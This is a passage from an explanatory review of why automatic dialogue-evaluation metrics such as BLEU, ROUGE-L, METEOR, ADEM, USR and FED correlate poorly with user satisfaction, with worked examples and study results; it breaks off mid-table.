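# Why automated metrics fail to capture user satisfaction in dialogue systems

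## User satisfaction and the scores that stand in for it

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language, by text or voice. Examples include customer-service chatbots, voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, and general assistants such as ChatGPT. Asking users whether they are satisfied is slow and expensive, so developers rely heavily on automatic metrics, which are scores that a computer calculates for a reply or a whole conversation without consulting anyone. These scores guide many development decisions, but they often don't match what users report.

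*Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) includes an exchange in which a user asked ChatGPT for an Instagram bio for a shop that sells Apple Watches. ChatGPT wrote one that opened with "Timekeepers of Innovation". The user replied "SHORTER" and marked the bio as dissatisfying. The exchange comes from a set of 107 English conversations in which users themselves labelled the replies that disappointed them. The bio is fluent and on topic and would score high on both qualities, but the user wanted something briefer.

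Many studies cited as evidence of the gap between automated metrics and user satisfaction collected no ratings from users. In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) showed 25 volunteers from a computer science department part of a conversation and asked them to rate how appropriate a possible reply was, from 1 to 5. The ratings correlated weakly or not at all with the automatic metrics of the time. In one case, a Twitter user had just written of never having felt sadder, and the proposed reply included the words "i 'm just so happy for you". The reply scored well on several metrics, but the volunteers rated it poorly. The volunteers were judging as readers, though, and the Twitter user gave no rating. The study measured how far metrics differ from outsiders' views of quality, which may be more or less than they differ from users' satisfaction.

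### What satisfaction is

User satisfaction is how well a system met a person's needs and expectations, as reported by that person, usually in a rating. *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues, 2026) contains an invented chat that helps to distinguish satisfaction from several related concepts. A customer wants to return a pair of shoes. The chatbot, which uses prewritten replies, does not understand the request and asks the customer to rephrase it. The customer types "Returns". The chatbot now recognises the topic, but it replies that it cannot help with that yet and transfers the customer to a human employee, with an estimated wait of ten minutes. The employee creates a return label and promises a refund in three working days, and the customer signs off with "Yes thank you".

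Reply quality is a property of the text, and this chatbot's replies are fluent and polite because a person wrote them in advance. Task success is whether the job got done, which it did here, though the employee did it. Preference is a choice between alternatives, so the customer may prefer a handover to an error message and like neither. Engagement is how much a person interacts with the system, and here some of the interaction happened only because the chatbot was failing. Benefit to the user is what changes for the person afterwards, such as a refund, a better exam result or better health, and it can come long after the rating.

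None of these is enough to determine how satisfied the customer was. Braggaar and colleagues suppose that the customer would be content with the conversation as a whole but unhappy with the chatbot's part in it, so they recommend asking about the two separately.

Satisfaction also depends on what users expect and perceive. According to expectation-confirmation theory, which came out of consumer research in 1980, satisfaction depends on how a product's perceived performance compares with what the buyer expected. Two customers can therefore receive identical replies and differ in how satisfied they are, but a score calculated from the replies alone has to be the same for both. Braggaar and colleagues cite a 1996 study in which the time people felt they had waited predicted their satisfaction better than the time they had actually waited, and a log file records only the actual time.

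### How 122 studies defined and measured it

The shoe-return chat comes from a systematic review by Braggaar and colleagues. They searched four databases in December 2021, screened 3,458 records and kept 122 studies that evaluated systems for a defined task. They counted 109 constructs, the abstract qualities that a study sets out to measure. Satisfaction was the most common, followed by correctness, quality and efficiency.

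The studies did not share one concept of satisfaction. Some followed a 1997 definition, in which satisfied users get the information they want, feel comfortable with the system and wait an acceptable time. Others followed expectation-confirmation theory and asked whether the system had met users' expectations. Few authors defined their constructs, and some definitions of the same term were incompatible.

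The questionnaires varied too. One study had users give a single rating from 0 to 5. Another used four questions, and another drew on a set of six that included "The service agent did what I expected". Some borrowed the System Usability Scale, which has ten general statements such as "I thought the system was easy to use", or a questionnaire about software interfaces with an item on how clearly the screen organises information. A chatbot could score well on ease of use and still fail to do what the user needed, such as returning a pair of shoes. A metric that tracks "satisfaction" in one of these studies might therefore fail to track it in the next because the users answered a different question.

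Every study that measured satisfaction did so by asking people, and none computed it automatically. Nearly all used surveys or ratings, but one collected informal comments and one had users compare versions of a system. By contrast, researchers used BLEU, a metric that counts the word sequences a reply shares with a reply written by a person, to measure more than five different constructs. The review excluded papers that relied only on BLEU or similar accuracy scores, so its figures cannot show how often developers evaluate systems without users. It also excluded spoken and open-domain systems.

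### Kinds of system and kinds of rater

Task-oriented systems complete a defined job, such as a booking, while open-domain systems exist for free conversation. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2019) describes the ideal task-oriented dialogue as one that satisfies the user's goal in as few interactions as possible, whereas builders of conversational systems usually want longer dialogues. A long conversation can therefore be a bad sign for a task-oriented system and a good sign for an open-domain one. With a task-oriented system, evaluators can check whether the job got done and how long it took, and the PARADISE model of 1997 uses such measures to predict users' ratings. Open-domain systems have no defined job to check, and *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (Mehri, Choi and colleagues, 2022)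 calls for metrics that capture whether their conversations are engaging, interesting and coherent. General assistants such as ChatGPT do both kinds of work, sometimes within one conversation.

The source of a rating matters as much as the type of system. A first-party rating comes from the person who had the conversation, and a third-party rating comes from someone who only read or heard it. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (Finch and Choi, 2020) surveyed 20 papers on open-domain systems and found that 16 had people rate excerpts they had read, while only two had the raters talk to the system themselves. The papers used 21 differently worded rating dimensions, 11 of which appeared in a single paper. Finch and Choi reduced these to eight and defined one of them, quality, as the overall quality of the dialogue and satisfaction with it, which combines a property of the text and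 a state of the user in one number.

Papers published in 2026 still use "satisfaction" loosely. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), outside annotators judged which of two systems the user would find more satisfying, and were told to ignore task success. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests AI agents that operate a computer for someone, takes its satisfaction ratings from a simulated user, an automated judge and two human annotators who worked from session records. These measurements may be useful, but they are estimates of a user's satisfaction made by someone or something else.

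### Correlation

Researchers usually report the agreement between a metric and people's ratings as a correlation, a number from −1 to 1. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Spearman's measures how closely they put things in the same order. Suppose a metric gives each of five conversations a score out of 10, and the five users rate the same conversations from 1 to 5.

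| Conversation | Metric score | User rating | Score minus its mean (5) | Rating minus its mean (3) | Product | Rank by score | Rank by rating | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | −3 | −2 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 4 | −2 | 1 | −2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 10 | 2 | 5 | −1 | −5 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
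| Sum | | | | | 1 | | | 14 |

Pearson's correlation is the sum of the products divided by a term that adjusts for the spread of the scores and the ratings. The squared distances from the mean add up to 40 for the scores and 10 for the ratings, so this term is the square root of 40 × 10, or 20. The sum of the products is 1, so the correlation is 1/20, or 0.05, which is practically no linear relationship.

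Spearman's correlation uses only the ranks. When there are no ties among n items, it equals 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1)). Here that is 1 − 84/120, or 0.3.

Conversation E, which resembles the Instagram bio, lowers the correlations most because it has the best score of the five but an unhappy user. Without it, the other four conversations give a Pearson correlation of 0.83 and a Spearman correlation of 0.80. E lowers Pearson more because its score is far above the rest, while Spearman uses only ranks and places E just one rank above the next conversation. Adding two points to every score would leave both correlations unchanged, so a high correlation is no evidence that the scores are right in absolute terms.

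The correlation between a metric and human ratings also depends on whether researchers compare scores and ratings for single replies (the turn level), for whole conversations (the dialogue level) or as averages for each system (the system level). *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) tested 23 metrics on ten sets of conversations that annotators had rated for quality. On one set of 300 replies, METEOR, a word-overlap metric that also accepts synonyms, had a Pearson correlation with the annotators' ratings of 0.336 at the turn level and 0.943 at the system level. On another set, of 2,200 conversations with chatbots, the FlowScore metric had a correlation of 0.147 at the dialogue level and 0.907 at the system level.

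Much of the jump comes from averaging, which partly cancels out errors on single replies or conversations. A system-level figure can help a developer choose between systems, but it gives almost no indication of whether the metric would detect a particular user's dissatisfaction.

System-level correlations can also be uninformative. One of the sets contained replies from only two systems, and a straight line passes through any two points, so every system-level correlation there was exactly 1 or −1. The correlation was −1 for METEOR and 1 for ROUGE-L, another word-overlap metric. Yeh and colleagues marked those Pearson correlations as statistically insignificant.

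### The assumptions behind the stand-ins

Each stand-in for a user's rating depends on an assumption that connects it to satisfaction.

1. A good reply resembles a reference reply, meaning one that a person wrote for the same point in the conversation. BLEU and METEOR depend on this. Both come from machine translation, where the range of correct answers is much narrower than in conversation.
2. A program can learn what quality is from dialogue data or annotators' ratings, and then recognise it in new conversations. In 2022 Mehri and colleagues reported that trained metrics agreed only moderately with human judgement and struggled to generalise.
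3. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can apply the same standard when a prompt asks it to. Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, tested four models on 1,636 recorded conversations between strangers, with the participants' own survey answers as the yardstick. The best Spearman correlation was 0.32. The strangers were talking to each other, so the result carries over to conversations with machines only by analogy.
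4. An outsider can see what the user felt. Müller and Barroso Gstrein (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, had outsiders rate transcripts on many separate qualities, satisfaction among them, and found that many of the ratings collapsed into one general impression.
5. Users' ratings are a stable yardstick, so that the same experience earns roughly the same number each time. If ratings have low reliability, meaning that much of their variation comes from the rater or from chance, even an excellent metric will appear to disagree with them.
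6. Users' words and behaviour reveal their satisfaction. "SHORTER" does give something away. The shoe customer's "Yes thank you" does not.

A metric that correlates with annotators' ratings may not correlate with users' own ratings, even when the two sets of ratings correlate with each other. Suppose that a metric has a Pearson correlation of 0.7 with annotators' ratings, and that annotators' ratings have a correlation of 0.7 with users' ratings. If the metric holds no information about users beyond what the annotators' ratings already hold, its correlation with users' ratings is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. Otherwise, the correlation could be anywhere from −0.02 to 1, because it must lie within √((1 − 0.7²) × (1 − 0.7²)), or 0.51, of 0.49. A metric that agrees fairly well with annotators could therefore be uncorrelated with users' ratings, and researchers can rule that out only by collecting ratings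 from users.

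## Scores that compare a reply with a reference reply

Many automatic metrics score a system's reply by how closely it resembles a reference reply. Researchers take a recorded conversation between people, cut it off after one message and keep the next one as the reference. The system writes its own reply to the same message, and a program calculates how similar the two replies are. The calculation takes seconds and gives the same result every time.

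### How BLEU works

Papineni (2002), who worked on BLEU at IBM, explained in *Machine Translation Evaluation* that the metric rates a translation by how close it is to the work of professional translators. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (Gupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) includes an exchange in which a restaurant customer asks for the check. One of the replies that people wrote for it was "I'll be right back with it". If this is the reference, it has six words, counting "I'll" as one.

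BLEU compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each length n, it calculates the n-gram precision, which is the fraction of the reply's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Each n-gram can count only as often as it occurs in the reference, a rule known as clipping. If the reference contains "it" once, clipping reduces the word precision of the reply "it it it it it it" from 6/6 to 1/6.

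BLEU-2 combines the precisions for single words and pairs of words by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product. BLEU-4, the most common version, takes the fourth root of the product of the precisions for runs of one, two, three and four words.

Precision alone would favour very short replies. "I'll be" has a word precision of 2/2 and a pair precision of 1/1, although it is useless to the customer. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty. If the reply has c words and the reference has r, the penalty is e^(1 − r/c) when c is less than r, and 1 otherwise. The full formula is:

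BLEU-N = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

For "I'll be", the penalty is e^(1 − 6/2), or 0.14, so its BLEU-2 score drops from 1 to 0.14. The same penalty would lower the score of the shorter Instagram bio the user asked for if the reference were as long as ChatGPT's first attempt.

Here are the scores for three possible replies to the restaurant customer. The last column is ROUGE-L, which the next subsection explains.

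| Reply | Words matched | Pairs matched | BLEU-2 | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I'll be right over with it | 5 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Of course, one moment please | 0 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| I'll be right back without it | 5 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.83 |

The first reply has a BLEU-2 score of √(5/6 × 3/5), or 0.71, with no brevity penalty because it is as long as the reference. The second is just as good an answer but scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference. The third is absurd but has the same BLEU-2 score as the first because it matches as many words and word pairs. Its BLEU-4 score is higher than that of the first reply, which has no run of four words in common with the reference. Programs often add a tiny constant to avoid exact zeros, which is called smoothing.

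Part of the problem is misuse of BLEU. It was designed to pool matches over a whole test set, with several references per sentence, but dialogue researchers have often used it to score single replies against one reference each.

### ROUGE-L, METEOR and word embeddings

ROUGE comes from research on automatic summaries. Its ROUGE-L version finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, even with other words in between. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the score as the length of this sequence divided by the length of the reference. "I'll be right over with it" shares the five-word sequence "I'll be right with it" with the six-word reference, so it scores 5/6, or 0.83. Other definitions also take the length of the reply into account.

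METEOR first aligns the words of the reply and the reference, matching identical words, words with the same stem, synonyms and paraphrases. It then calculates what share of each text has a match and combines the two shares. This helps when the reply has the same content as the reference in different words, but not when the content differs, as in "Of course, one moment please."

Embedding scores replace words with vectors, which are lists of numbers. A program computes the vectors from large amounts of text, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Researchers have compared whole replies in several ways:

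- Greedy Matching pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities.
- Embedding Average averages the vectors of all the words in each text and compares the two averages.
- Vector Extrema keeps, for each position in the vectors, the value furthest from zero among the words of the text. This gives more weight to distinctive words, because common words tend to have values near zero.
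- BERTScore uses vectors from BERT, a language model, which depend on the words around each word. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that it agrees with human judgement better than BLEU and ROUGE do, especially on paraphrases.

Embedding scores can recognise related words, but they can also miss an error that a reader would notice. *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* (2026) includes a generated sentence that states a game's age rating twice, the second time with the nonsensical explanation "t (for physical)". The sentence scored 0.92 on LaBSE, an embedding score for whole sentences.

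### The 2016 test

The volunteers' ratings in Liu and colleagues' 2016 study, introduced in the previous section, remain the best-known test of these metrics on dialogue. The study used Twitter conversations, which were mostly casual, and the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, in which people help each other with technical problems.

Liu and colleagues first compared five systems without any human ratings. Three retrieved existing messages from the dataset. Two of these used TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that are rare in the dataset, and the third, Dual Encoder, used neural networks. The other two systems, LSTM and HRED, generated new text with neural networks. The embedding scores differed clearly between systems. On Ubuntu, for example, HRED scored 0.58 on Embedding Average and LSTM scored 0.13. Without human ratings, however, these differences don't show whether the metrics measure quality.

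The volunteers' ratings did not support that conclusion. For each dataset, every volunteer rated 100 replies, five to each of 20 conversations. The five were a random message from elsewhere in the data, one reply each from TF-IDF, Dual Encoder and HRED, and one reply written by a person. Liu and colleagues dropped two volunteers whose ratings agreed poorly with the others' and compared the remaining 23 volunteers' ratings with the metrics' scores, reply by reply.

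| Metric | Spearman correlation, Twitter | Spearman correlation, Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Embedding Average | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Greedy Matching | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Vector Extrema | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |

On Twitter, the correlations for METEOR and ROUGE-L were not statistically significant, and on Ubuntu none of the correlations were. When Liu and colleagues split the volunteers at random into two halves of about a dozen people, the halves' average ratings had a correlation of about 0.95 on both datasets, so they were consistent enough for a good metric to match. Individual volunteers, though, agreed only moderately.

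Even the best result, for BLEU-2 on Twitter, depended partly on punctuation and stopwords (very common words such as "the"), which matter little to meaning. When Liu and colleagues removed them, its Spearman correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.20 and its Pearson correlation from 0.39 to 0.13. BLEU-4 was hardly a separate metric, because only four of the replies scored above a billionth and its correlation came from the smoothing constant, which let shorter matches slightly affect the score.

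In a second check, Liu and colleagues split the Twitter replies into those within about six words of the reference's length and those further from it. The average BLEU-2 score was 0.074 in the first group and 0.042 in the second, and BLEU-1 and METEOR were also significantly lower in the second. The volunteers' average ratings were 2.66 and 2.57, a difference that could easily be chance, so the metrics penalised differences in length that had no clear effect on the ratings.

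Liu and colleagues' results are weaker evidence about satisfaction than their fame suggests. With 100 replies, a correlation of 0.36 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.18 to 0.52, and the true uncertainty is larger because the replies come from only 20 conversations. For the same reason, the Ubuntu results are compatible with a weak positive correlation. The systems were also primitive by current standards. Four of the five replies to each message were sentences written by people, because the retrieval systems copied theirs, so the study largely tested whether a metric could recognise a human sentence that did not fit the conversation. The volunteers were also not the systems' users, as the previous section noted.

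### Many good replies to one message

The main reason for the low correlations is that a message can have many good replies with little in common, which researchers call the one-to-many problem. Gupta and colleagues give the example of an emergency call in which someone reports a break-in. The reference reply is "When was this break-in?", but the operator could equally well ask whether anyone is hurt or whether the burglar is still in the house, or say that help is on its way. Accepting synonyms is not enough, because these replies differ in meaning as well as wording.

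Translators of the same text choose different words and word orders, but their versions tend to overlap because they are all trying to express the same content. Papineni reported correlations between BLEU and human judgements of 0.99 for translations from Chinese into English and 0.98 for Arabic. BLEU pools its counts over many sentences, so these figures are more comparable to the system-level correlations in the previous section than to the reply-by-reply figures for Twitter and Ubuntu. Part of the difference between the correlations for translation and dialogue therefore comes from averaging.

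Some task-oriented dialogue systems work almost like translators. One component decides what to communicate, such as the name of an Italian restaurant near the museum, and another only puts it into words. Liu and colleagues expected BLEU to do better in these systems because fewer wordings are acceptable, but they did not test this. Word overlap can still mislead, since a sentence that names the wrong restaurant may differ from the correct one by a single word.

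The one-to-many problem also means that a bad reply can score well because it resembles the reference. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (Zhang and Traum, 2026) gives the reference "Yes, I love going to Disney World every year" and a reply that is identical except that it begins with "No". The reply contradicts itself but scores 89 out of 100 on BLEU. For a slightly different reference about visiting every year, the sensible reply "Yeah, we go there every year — it's my favorite trip" scores 3.

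Such errors matter most when a score decides which systems people evaluate. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Ji, Graham and colleagues, 2022) points out that the organisers of two competitions, ConvAI2 and the sixth Dialog System Technology Challenge, used automatic metrics to choose which entries human judges would rate. The metrics may have eliminated the entry that people would have liked best.

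### Adding more references

An obvious remedy is to collect several good replies to each message. Gupta and colleagues did this for the everyday conversations in DailyDialog. They cut 1,000 conversations at every possible point, which gave 6,740 contexts, and paid crowdworkers to write four new replies to each, or about 27,000 replies for one test set. In a check of 100 contexts, other workers judged 92% of the new replies appropriate or very appropriate, compared with 95% of the original references.

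The program compares a system's reply with each reference and keeps the highest score, so a reply needs to resemble only one of them. To test whether this helped, Gupta and colleagues took 100 contexts and collected 500 replies, one per context from each of four systems and a person. Five crowdworkers rated how appropriate each reply was, from 1 to 5.

| Metric | Spearman correlation, one reference | Spearman correlation, five references |
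|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| METEOR | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Greedy Matching | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Vector Extrema | 0.19 | 0.28 |

Using several references instead of one improved every metric and the ranking of systems. With one reference, the human replies had an average BLEU-2 score of 0.051, below three of the four systems. With several references, their average was 0.164, well above the best system's 0.106. However, two of the embedding scores, Greedy Matching and Vector Extrema, still rated a simple neural system slightly above the human replies.

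But the correlations were still low. The highest was 0.28, which means that the metric's ranking accounted for about 8% of the variation in the ranking by human ratings. The gain from extra references was steep up to three to five references, slowed after that and flattened out at about eight, so collecting more would probably not have brought the metrics close to human judgement.

The restaurant exchange suggests why. Its original reference was "ok, how was everything?", and crowdworkers added "I'll get it right away", "here is the check", "no problem, let me get your server" and "I'll be right back with it". Human raters gave one system's reply, "sure, I'll grab it and be right with you", an average of 5, and the extra references raised its BLEU-2 score from 0.03 to 0.33. A reply such as "Of course, one moment please" would still score 0 because it shares no words with any of the five references.

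Extra references have other drawbacks. Gupta and colleagues note that they raise the scores of dull replies too, and that some messages need more references than others. "What did you do yesterday?" has far more possible answers than "Would you like to dance?" Cheaper methods, such as searching a large collection of messages for other plausible replies, may not produce the variety of replies that people would really give. Most importantly, people have to write the references in advance for a fixed conversation. When a real user sends a new message, there is no reference to compare the reply with, so a developer cannot use these metrics to find out whether that user was satisfied.

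### Overlap scores in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use overlap scores heavily. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation presented at four major language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2025, using language models to extract the evaluation methods. About a quarter of the papers dealt with dialogue, and BLEU remained the most frequent automatic metric in those. The counts are approximate, because the models' output matched human readers' judgments of whether a paper used automatic metrics in only about three-quarters of a sample of 110 papers.

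Yang and colleagues blame what they call metric inertia. Existing datasets usually come with one reference per item, and BLEU is a quick way to use it. Researchers also rarely explain what they think the score means. In a sample of 50 papers, they named the quality BLEU was supposed to measure in only 12% of the mentions of it, and the qualities they named ranged from coherence to relevance.

These metrics have done no better in recent tests. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of metrics for generated text, found that studies often reported inconsistent results or no correlation with human judgement. Zhang and Traum showed how a metric can mislead developers when they re-examined LAPDOG, a 2023 chatbot that plays a character and retrieves short stories to enrich its replies. Its developers had trained and evaluated it with BLEU, ROUGE-L and F1, another word-overlap score.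 It beat the same model without the stories on all three.

Zhang and Traum found that the original code had deleted some messages from the conversations and assigned others to the wrong speaker, so even the reference reply might not fit the conversation. They retrained both versions on the full conversations, and the version without the stories scored higher on BLEU and ROUGE-L. Traum and a master's student then rated the replies to 20 conversations from 1 to 5. The replies averaged 2.83 without the stories and 2.45 with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The human replies averaged 3.85.

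The correlations between the three overlap scores and each person's ratings, averaged over the two versions, ranged from −0.01 to 0.19. The two people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.60 for LAPDOG and 0.49 for the other version. With only 20 replies per version, a metric with a true correlation of 0.4 could have appeared to have none. One of the raters also helped design the study, and neither was a user of the chatbot.

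LAPDOG is based on T5, a language model from 2019, so these results don't directly test current assistants. Reference scores are likely to do worse on those, partly because of the length of their replies. If a reference has ten words and an assistant gives a helpful answer of 200 words, clipping allows at most ten of the answer's words to count as matches. Its word precision therefore cannot exceed 10/200, or 0.05, even if it contains the entire reference. BLEU's brevity penalty applies only to short replies, but long ones still lose points through precision.

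Another reason is that the system's reply may be better than the reference. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, argues that comparison with a human-written reference makes no sense when researchers expect the system's text to be better than the human's. In 2016 a high score could at least show that a weak system had produced something similar to a competent human reply. If the system now writes better replies than the human did, every improvement that takes it further from the reference lowers its score.

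Embedding scores are less sensitive to wording, but they still treat one person's reply as the standard. In *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks*, "Sure." was an acceptable way to agree with someone, and the references included "Yeah" and "I totally understand". LaBSE gave "Sure." 0.56, and BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings, gave it 0.09. In 2016, Liu and colleagues suggested that a better metric might need to consider the conversation itself and learn how to do so from human ratings.

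## Scores learned from dialogue data and human ratings

*Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2017) introduced ADEM (Automatic Dialogue Evaluation Model), a metric that takes the conversation into account and learns from human ratings. Four of the six researchers behind the 2016 test helped build it. Other researchers then designed metrics that need no reference reply, so they can score a reply to any message. The table compares ADEM with two of these, USR and FED.

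| Metric | Input | Training signal | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADEM (2017) | Conversation, reference reply, system's reply | Crowdworkers' ratings of replies | One score, roughly from 1 to 5 |
| USR (2020) | Conversation, system's reply, sometimes a fact the reply should use | Whether a message is the real next one or a random one | A score for each of several qualities and one overall |
| FED (2020) | Conversation, including the system's reply | None beyond the language model's general training | A score for each of 18 qualities |

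### ADEM: a model fitted to ratings

Lowe and colleagues paid crowdworkers to rate, from 1 to 5, how appropriate 4,104 replies to Twitter messages were. Each reply got one rating. Most of the replies came from three systems in the 2016 test, and people wrote the rest. Lowe and colleagues trained their metric, ADEM, on 2,872 of the rated replies.

A neural network turns the conversation, the reference reply and the system's reply into vectors of 50 numbers each, which the formula calls c, r and r̂. ADEM then calculates:

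score = (cᵀMr̂ + rᵀNr̂ − α) / β

The term cᵀMr̂ is large when the reply's vector resembles the conversation's, and rᵀNr̂ is large when it resembles the reference's. M and N are grids of numbers that determine which kinds of resemblance count, and α and β are constants that bring the score into the range from 1 to 5. Suppose c = (1, 2), r = (0, 3), r̂ = (2, 1), α = 1 and β = 2, and that M and N leave the vectors unchanged, as they do before training. The score, (cᵀMr̂ + rᵀNr̂ − α)/β, would be (4 + 3 − 1)/2 = 3. If a crowdworker had given the reply a 5, the squared error would be 4. Training adjusts M and N to minimize the sum of these errors.

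On 616 replies that ADEM had not trained on, its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.43 with human ratings, compared with 0.10 for ROUGE and 0.05 for BLEU-2. But its scores for individual replies were often odd. When someone asked "were the oysters worth the wait?", the reply "they were!" got a 5 from the crowdworker and 3.09 from ADEM, which gave 3.41 to a vaguer reply that began "i'm not sure". Lowe and colleagues attributed such cautious scores to the squared error, which penalizes wrong extreme scores heavily, so the model learns to stay near the average.

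They also trained ADEM on replies from three of the four sources and tested it on the fourth. Across the four possible splits, the correlation averaged 0.15, down from 0.43, and it was 0.03 when Dual Encoder was the source left out. Some of the drop may be because replies from a single source differ less in quality. But if so, part of the original 0.43 came from recognising which source had written a reply.

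One of ADEM's developers later reported in ML Retrospectives that, in an experiment the paper had left out, ADEM's scores had no correlation with the volunteers' ratings of Twitter replies from the 2016 test. A student had also sent the developers the results of a check on 84 handmade replies, in which ADEM gave short replies an average score of 3.5 whether or not they were relevant. The crowdworkers who wrote the human replies had kept them as short as they could, so ADEM had learned to associate shortness with quality. The developers had tried to correct for length during training, but probably not enough.

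### USR: telling real replies from random ones

Ratings are expensive, but recorded conversations already contain plenty of acceptable replies. *USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) uses them to train RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to distinguish real replies from random messages. For the restaurant customer who asked for the check, the model receives the request once with "I'll be right back with it", labeled "real", and once with a random message from elsewhere, such as "I play the drums", labeled "random". After many such pairs, it can estimate the probability that a new reply is the real one. A dull reply such as "I don't know" appears as both a real and a random message, so its probability should end up near 0.5.

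Another part of USR hides each word of the reply in turn and has RoBERTa estimate how probable that word is, given the words around it. A reply like "Me bring check will" would score badly. A third part repeats the real-or-random task, replacing the conversation with a fact that the reply is supposed to use.

A formula then combines these scores into one. Its weights come from human ratings, although Mehri and Eskenazi describe USR as unsupervised, meaning that it learns without such ratings. Dialogue researchers rated replies on overall quality and on five specific qualities, such as how natural and how interesting they were. The weights reflect how much each of the five contributed to the overall rating.

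USR's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.42 with human ratings of overall quality on Topical-Chat, a collection of conversations about given facts, and 0.47 on PersonaChat, in which the speakers play characters. METEOR, the best word-overlap metric, reached 0.34 and 0.25. Mehri and Eskenazi recommended using USR alongside human evaluation to tune systems during development, and warned against using it to claim that one system is better than another.

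### FED: predicting the user's next message

*Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT* (2020) presents FED, a metric that uses DialoGPT, a language model trained on Reddit discussions, to stand in for the user without further training. Researchers write a positive and a negative follow-up for each quality being scored, and FED calculates how likely DialoGPT would be to produce each one after the conversation. The score is the likelihood of the positive follow-up minus that of the negative one.

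Suppose a developer wants to know whether the Apple Watch bio in the first section was too long. The positive follow-up might be "Perfect length, thanks!" and the negative one "That's too long." If DialoGPT assigns them log-likelihoods of −14 and −11, the score is −14 − (−11) = −3, which suggests a complaint is more likely than praise.

Of the three designs, FED comes closest to measuring satisfaction, because its score depends on a predicted reaction to the reply and not only on the reply itself. But the prediction is for a typical Reddit user, and the real user may have wanted something else. FED also detects only the complaints that researchers thought of in advance.

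### How the metrics compared on ten datasets

Developers had mostly tested their metrics on their own data, but Yeh and colleagues compared all 23 metrics on the same ten datasets. The table gives the Spearman correlations for single replies on the six datasets that include reference replies. GRADE and DEB are later metrics that also learn to tell suitable replies from unsuitable ones. GRADE tracks how the topic moves from one message to the next, and DEB was trained on deliberately misleading replies as well as good ones.

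| Metric | Topical-Chat | PersonaChat | ConvAI2 | DailyDialog | Empathetic Dialogues | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| ADEM | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.12 |
| USR | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| GRADE | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| DEB | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| FED | −0.14 | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.06 | −0.04 | −0.08 |

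Yeh and colleagues concluded that most metrics did best on the data their developers had used. ADEM's scores had almost no correlation with human ratings on any dataset, apart from a weak one on Twitter replies, the kind of data it was trained on. USR did well on Topical-Chat and PersonaChat, where its developers had tested it, and on ConvAI2, which is similar to PersonaChat, but it failed on everyday conversations from DailyDialog. GRADE did best on ConvAI2, one of the three datasets its developers had collected. Yeh and colleagues found that the best metrics for single replies were USR, GRADE, DEB and USL-H.

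How well a metric performed also depended on the quality of the chatbots. On the Twitter set, where fairly simple systems had written the replies, METEOR beat every learned metric in the table. Such systems often produce irrelevant replies, and word overlap is enough to catch many of those. METEOR was much less useful for DailyDialog and Empathetic Dialogues, whose replies came from better systems.

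The ranking changed again when Yeh and colleagues compared scores for whole conversations. They used two sets of conversations. FED's developers had collected the first, which contains about 125 conversations with people and chatbots. The second contains the 2,200 chatbot conversations from the DSTC9 competition that were mentioned in the first section. DynaEval, which appears in the next table, was trained to tell well-formed conversations from damaged ones.

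| Metric | FED set, single replies | FED set, whole conversations | DSTC9, whole conversations | DSTC9, system averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
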